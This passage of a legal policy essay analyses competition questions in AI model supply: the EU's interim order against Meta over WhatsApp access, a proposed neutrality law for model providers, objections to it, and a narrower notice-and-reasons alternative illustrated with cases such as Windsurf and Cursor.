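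To issue its order, the Commission had to show that Meta appeared to be breaking the law and that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm to competition. It found that Meta had apparently been dominant in consumer messaging since at least January 2023 (Agence Europe, *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*). On urgency, it reasoned that new assistants had a chance to challenge large companies while the market was young and could not easily recover that chance later. The Commission's only other such order under the current procedure was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*).

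Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product at the expense of European businesses that pay for it. The objection is partly fair for OpenAI, which could afford a fee, but much weaker for a start-up like Luzia. The Commission has since published its full decision. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission did not accept Meta's other arguments, that assistants could do without WhatsApp, that technical strain justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The main investigation is still open, so the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

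An American court would probably have allowed the exclusion. Meta had dealt with the assistants before and still served other businesses, as the *Aspen Skiing* test requires for liability. But Meta also claimed technical strain, and one conceivable reason other than excluding competitors can be enough to avoid liability under that test. The Commission, by contrast, could examine Meta's claim and reject it.

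Even in this unusually fast case, assistants went without free access for almost five months, and a company with little cash might not last that long. The Commission's reasoning also depends on WhatsApp's dominance in messaging, so it protects model providers that need someone else's app to reach users but offers little help to developers who lose access to a model.

### The neutrality proposal

In January 2026 Ramzanali and Rajan proposed a neutrality law, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that would apply to model providers whether or not they have a monopoly. It would require them to serve similar customers on similar terms, including customers who compete with them. English courts have similarly required innkeepers to serve travellers without discrimination since at least the fourteenth century, and American laws later imposed such duties on railways, telephone companies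 and banks.

The draft statute takes its main clause from the Communications Act of 1934. The draft would forbid a model provider to discriminate unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated customers". The ban would cover prices, discounts, trials, speed, rate limits, reliability and the choice of model versions. It would apply when the provider supplies its own products or companies in which it has invested. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, a legal assistant that uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI could not give Harvey faster service than a rival legal assistant in the same position.

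The draft then forbids a provider to:

- sell access to a model in a bundle with a product that the model does not need;
- favour its own products, investors or partners when chips are short;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once;
- use private business information from an outside app to compete with that app.

Providers would also have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and on quality. They could still sell faster service at a higher price if they offered it openly.

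These duties would have several exceptions. A provider would not have to serve companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or appear on certain government lists of sanctioned or dangerous organisations. It could still comply with laws and court orders, act against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity, and prevent or respond to security incidents.

The draft's bundling ban, if read literally, could forbid a subscription that combines a chatbot with an office program. The draft covers anyone who offers a model, so a small company that hosts an open-weight model would have the same duties as Google. It also does not specify who would enforce the law, though it suggests the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency.

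Ramzanali and Rajan describe four ways to get neutrality: an act of Congress, an FTC regulation, a court order in an antitrust case, or a voluntary promise by the companies. They prefer an act of Congress, because an FTC regulation would face legal challenges and a court order would bind only one company at a time. Net neutrality, which imposed a similar duty on internet service providers, supports their view. The Federal Communications Commission restored its net neutrality rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the agency lacked the authority to impose them. California's net neutrality law survived a court challenge in 2022, so states could also act.

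Congress has not passed the proposal. An earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products, but only once the FTC and the Justice Department had jointly designated them. In a related problem in AI, an FTC study found that a cloud company had given a large AI developer it had partnered with priority over a start-up for access to its best chips, according to Ramzanali and Rajan.

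### What the draft would have changed

Ramzanali and Rajan say that Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf's access under their rule. They are probably right, because Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, another code editor. Anthropic would have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in a similar position to Cursor. If a court accepted that, the law would fail in the cases it is meant for, so Congress should state that ownership by a competitor does not by itself make a customer different. The chip shortage would not have been a defence if Anthropic had cut Windsurf's capacity to keep more for Claude Code.

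Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to justify refusing to supply Astra to Cursor, because providers must make model versions equally available. OpenAI would have relied on the exception for deceptive or illegal activity, citing Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. But that admission concerned xAI, which is a separate company in the same group as Cursor, and breaking a supplier's terms is not always illegal. A court would have had to decide how much suspicion justifies a refusal. The draft would also have made it harder for Anthropic to block xAI's engineers from using its models in Cursor, because it forbids discrimination against a class of persons as well as against direct customers.

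The neutrality rule would not have helped anyone who lost Fable 5 in the June 2026 suspension, because Anthropic was obeying a government order and cut off every customer equally. The rule would not have applied to the government's decisions, so it would not have prevented the order from favouring OpenAI by not restricting its competing product.

The rule might have exposed the hidden limits on Fable 5 sooner, because Anthropic would have had to publish any policy that reduced quality for requests about frontier AI development. The rule is harder to apply to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's trusted-access programme, because a software company outside the programme could claim to be in the same position as one inside it. Anthropic would reply that it was preventing security incidents, and the draft does not say how closely a court should examine that justification.

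### Objections to neutrality

#### Investment

The main objection to requiring AI companies to supply competitors is the same as the first argument in *Trinko*. Companies that spend enormous sums training models might spend less if they had to share them, and their rivals might stop developing their own. Losing access to Claude gave xAI another reason to build its own coding models, and American courts want to preserve that kind of competition.

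But a provider under a neutrality rule still chooses its prices and gets paid for every token. In the earlier example, a cutoff costs the provider $10 for each customer the builder had and gains it $15. The rule takes away the $5 difference, but the provider keeps the $10 it was already earning from token sales. A loss of that size is unlikely to stop anyone from training a model. The rule also encourages builders to invest. A provider that must charge new and old customers the same price cannot quietly raise it for those who would find it hardest to leave, because the increase would drive away new customers too.

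Distillation makes the objection much stronger, since a rival that copies a model takes some of the value of the original investment. The draft has no explicit exception for it. The December agreement between OpenAI and SpaceX suggests that limits on how a customer may use a model's output can sometimes make supply acceptable. A better draft would let a provider impose such limits on any competitor and cut off one that breaks them.

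#### Prices

A regulator would have to decide which price differences are unreasonable. This is fairly simple when two code editors buy the same tokens in similar amounts, but much harder when one of the customers is the provider's own product. A heavy user of Claude Code can pay far less for a subscription than the same tokens would cost at API prices. If Claude Code had to count as a similar customer, the regulator would need to work out what Anthropic charges itself, how heavily the average subscriber uses the plan, and how much of the gap is an ordinary bulk discount.

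American courts have avoided such questions. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that internet companies could not challenge the narrow gap between a telephone company's wholesale and retail prices, because the telephone company had no antitrust duty to supply them. In the WhatsApp case, the European Commission avoided having to set new terms by restoring the old ones. That worked because assistants had been using WhatsApp on known terms a few months before, but a newly released model has no old terms to restore.

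One reply is that published prices would prevent many disputes, because builders could see what others pay. Regulators could also examine only how the provider treats outside customers and leave its own products alone. That would be easier to enforce but would miss much of the conflict of interest that worries Ramzanali and Rajan.

#### Scarce chips

Suppose a provider is short of chips and has only 80 units of computing, while its own app needs 40 and two outside developers need 30 each. If it serves its own app fully, each developer gets 20, a third less than it needs. If it cuts everyone by a fifth, the app gets 32 and each developer gets 24.

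Equal cuts are fair but may be wasteful, because some customers need the computing more urgently than others. Customers might also exaggerate their needs to get a larger share, so the provider would have to base the cuts on past use, which would put new builders at a disadvantage. Charging more for priority solves both problems, and the draft allows it. Small builders could then lose out to richer ones, but the provider could not use the shortage as an excuse to favor certain customers. Anthropic already publishes different service levels and limits that it could build on.

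#### Safety cutoffs

A provider that discovers an attack has to close accounts immediately. If a nondiscrimination rule exposed it to a lawsuit each time, it might delay while its lawyers decided what "similarly situated" means, and the harm could occur in the meantime. A hostile customer could also use the rule to demand reasons that reveal how the provider detects misuse.

The draft's exception for preventing security incidents deals with this, but it is so broad that almost any refusal to supply an advanced model could qualify, including one that happens to hurt a competitor. A provider would have less room to use safety as a pretext if it had to apply the same safety criteria to its own products, record its reason when it acts, and defend the decision afterwards. Courts could then examine a cutoff without delaying it. Judges would still struggle to assess a claim that a model is too dangerous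 for a particular customer, because the provider holds most of the evidence.

### A narrower duty of notice and reasons

Congress could instead leave providers free to drop a customer, raise prices or retire a model, but require them to give a fixed period of notice and written reasons. Providers could still act at once to obey the law or stop serious misuse. The EU's platform-to-business regulation already imposes many of these requirements on app stores and marketplaces.

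The table compares the two approaches in five cases from earlier sections, assuming that the notice period is six months and that Reddit faced the same rules as a model provider.

| Case | Neutrality rule | Six months' notice and written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's price for Apollo, 2023 | Little help, unless Reddit's own app counts as a similar customer | Five more months to raise prices or close |
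| Windsurf, 2025 | Probably forbids the cutoff | Keeps access until December 2025 |
| Cursor, 2026 | Requires supply, including Astra, unless OpenAI proves its suspicion | Keeps existing models until late February 2027 |
| Retirement of GPT-4.1, 2027 | No help, since everyone loses it | Three more months to move |
| Suspension of Fable 5, 2026 | No help | No help |

A notice requirement would have protected Windsurf almost as well as a neutrality rule. The reported sale to OpenAI that prompted the cutoff collapsed a month later, so 60 days' notice would have preserved Windsurf's access until after the deal fell through. The 30 days in the European regulation would have ended shortly before the collapse.

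A duty of notice applies to everyone, so a court does not have to decide which customers are similar or what price is fair. It also covers retirements, which affect far more developers than disputes with competitors do. Requiring a provider to give reasons would discourage it from inventing them later. Twitter, for example, would have had to name the rule it was enforcing on the day it shut out Tweetbot, instead of writing one a week later.

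A provider that is willing to wait can still exclude a competitor under the narrower duty. A coding tool that gets six months' notice and then loses the best model may still fail, particularly if the provider can deny it every new model in the meantime. Notice also gives a suspected copier six more months of output, so a provider would need the right to limit how that customer uses it. A neutrality rule would protect builders like the coding tool better, but only if courts can tell a genuine safety reason from a commercial one.
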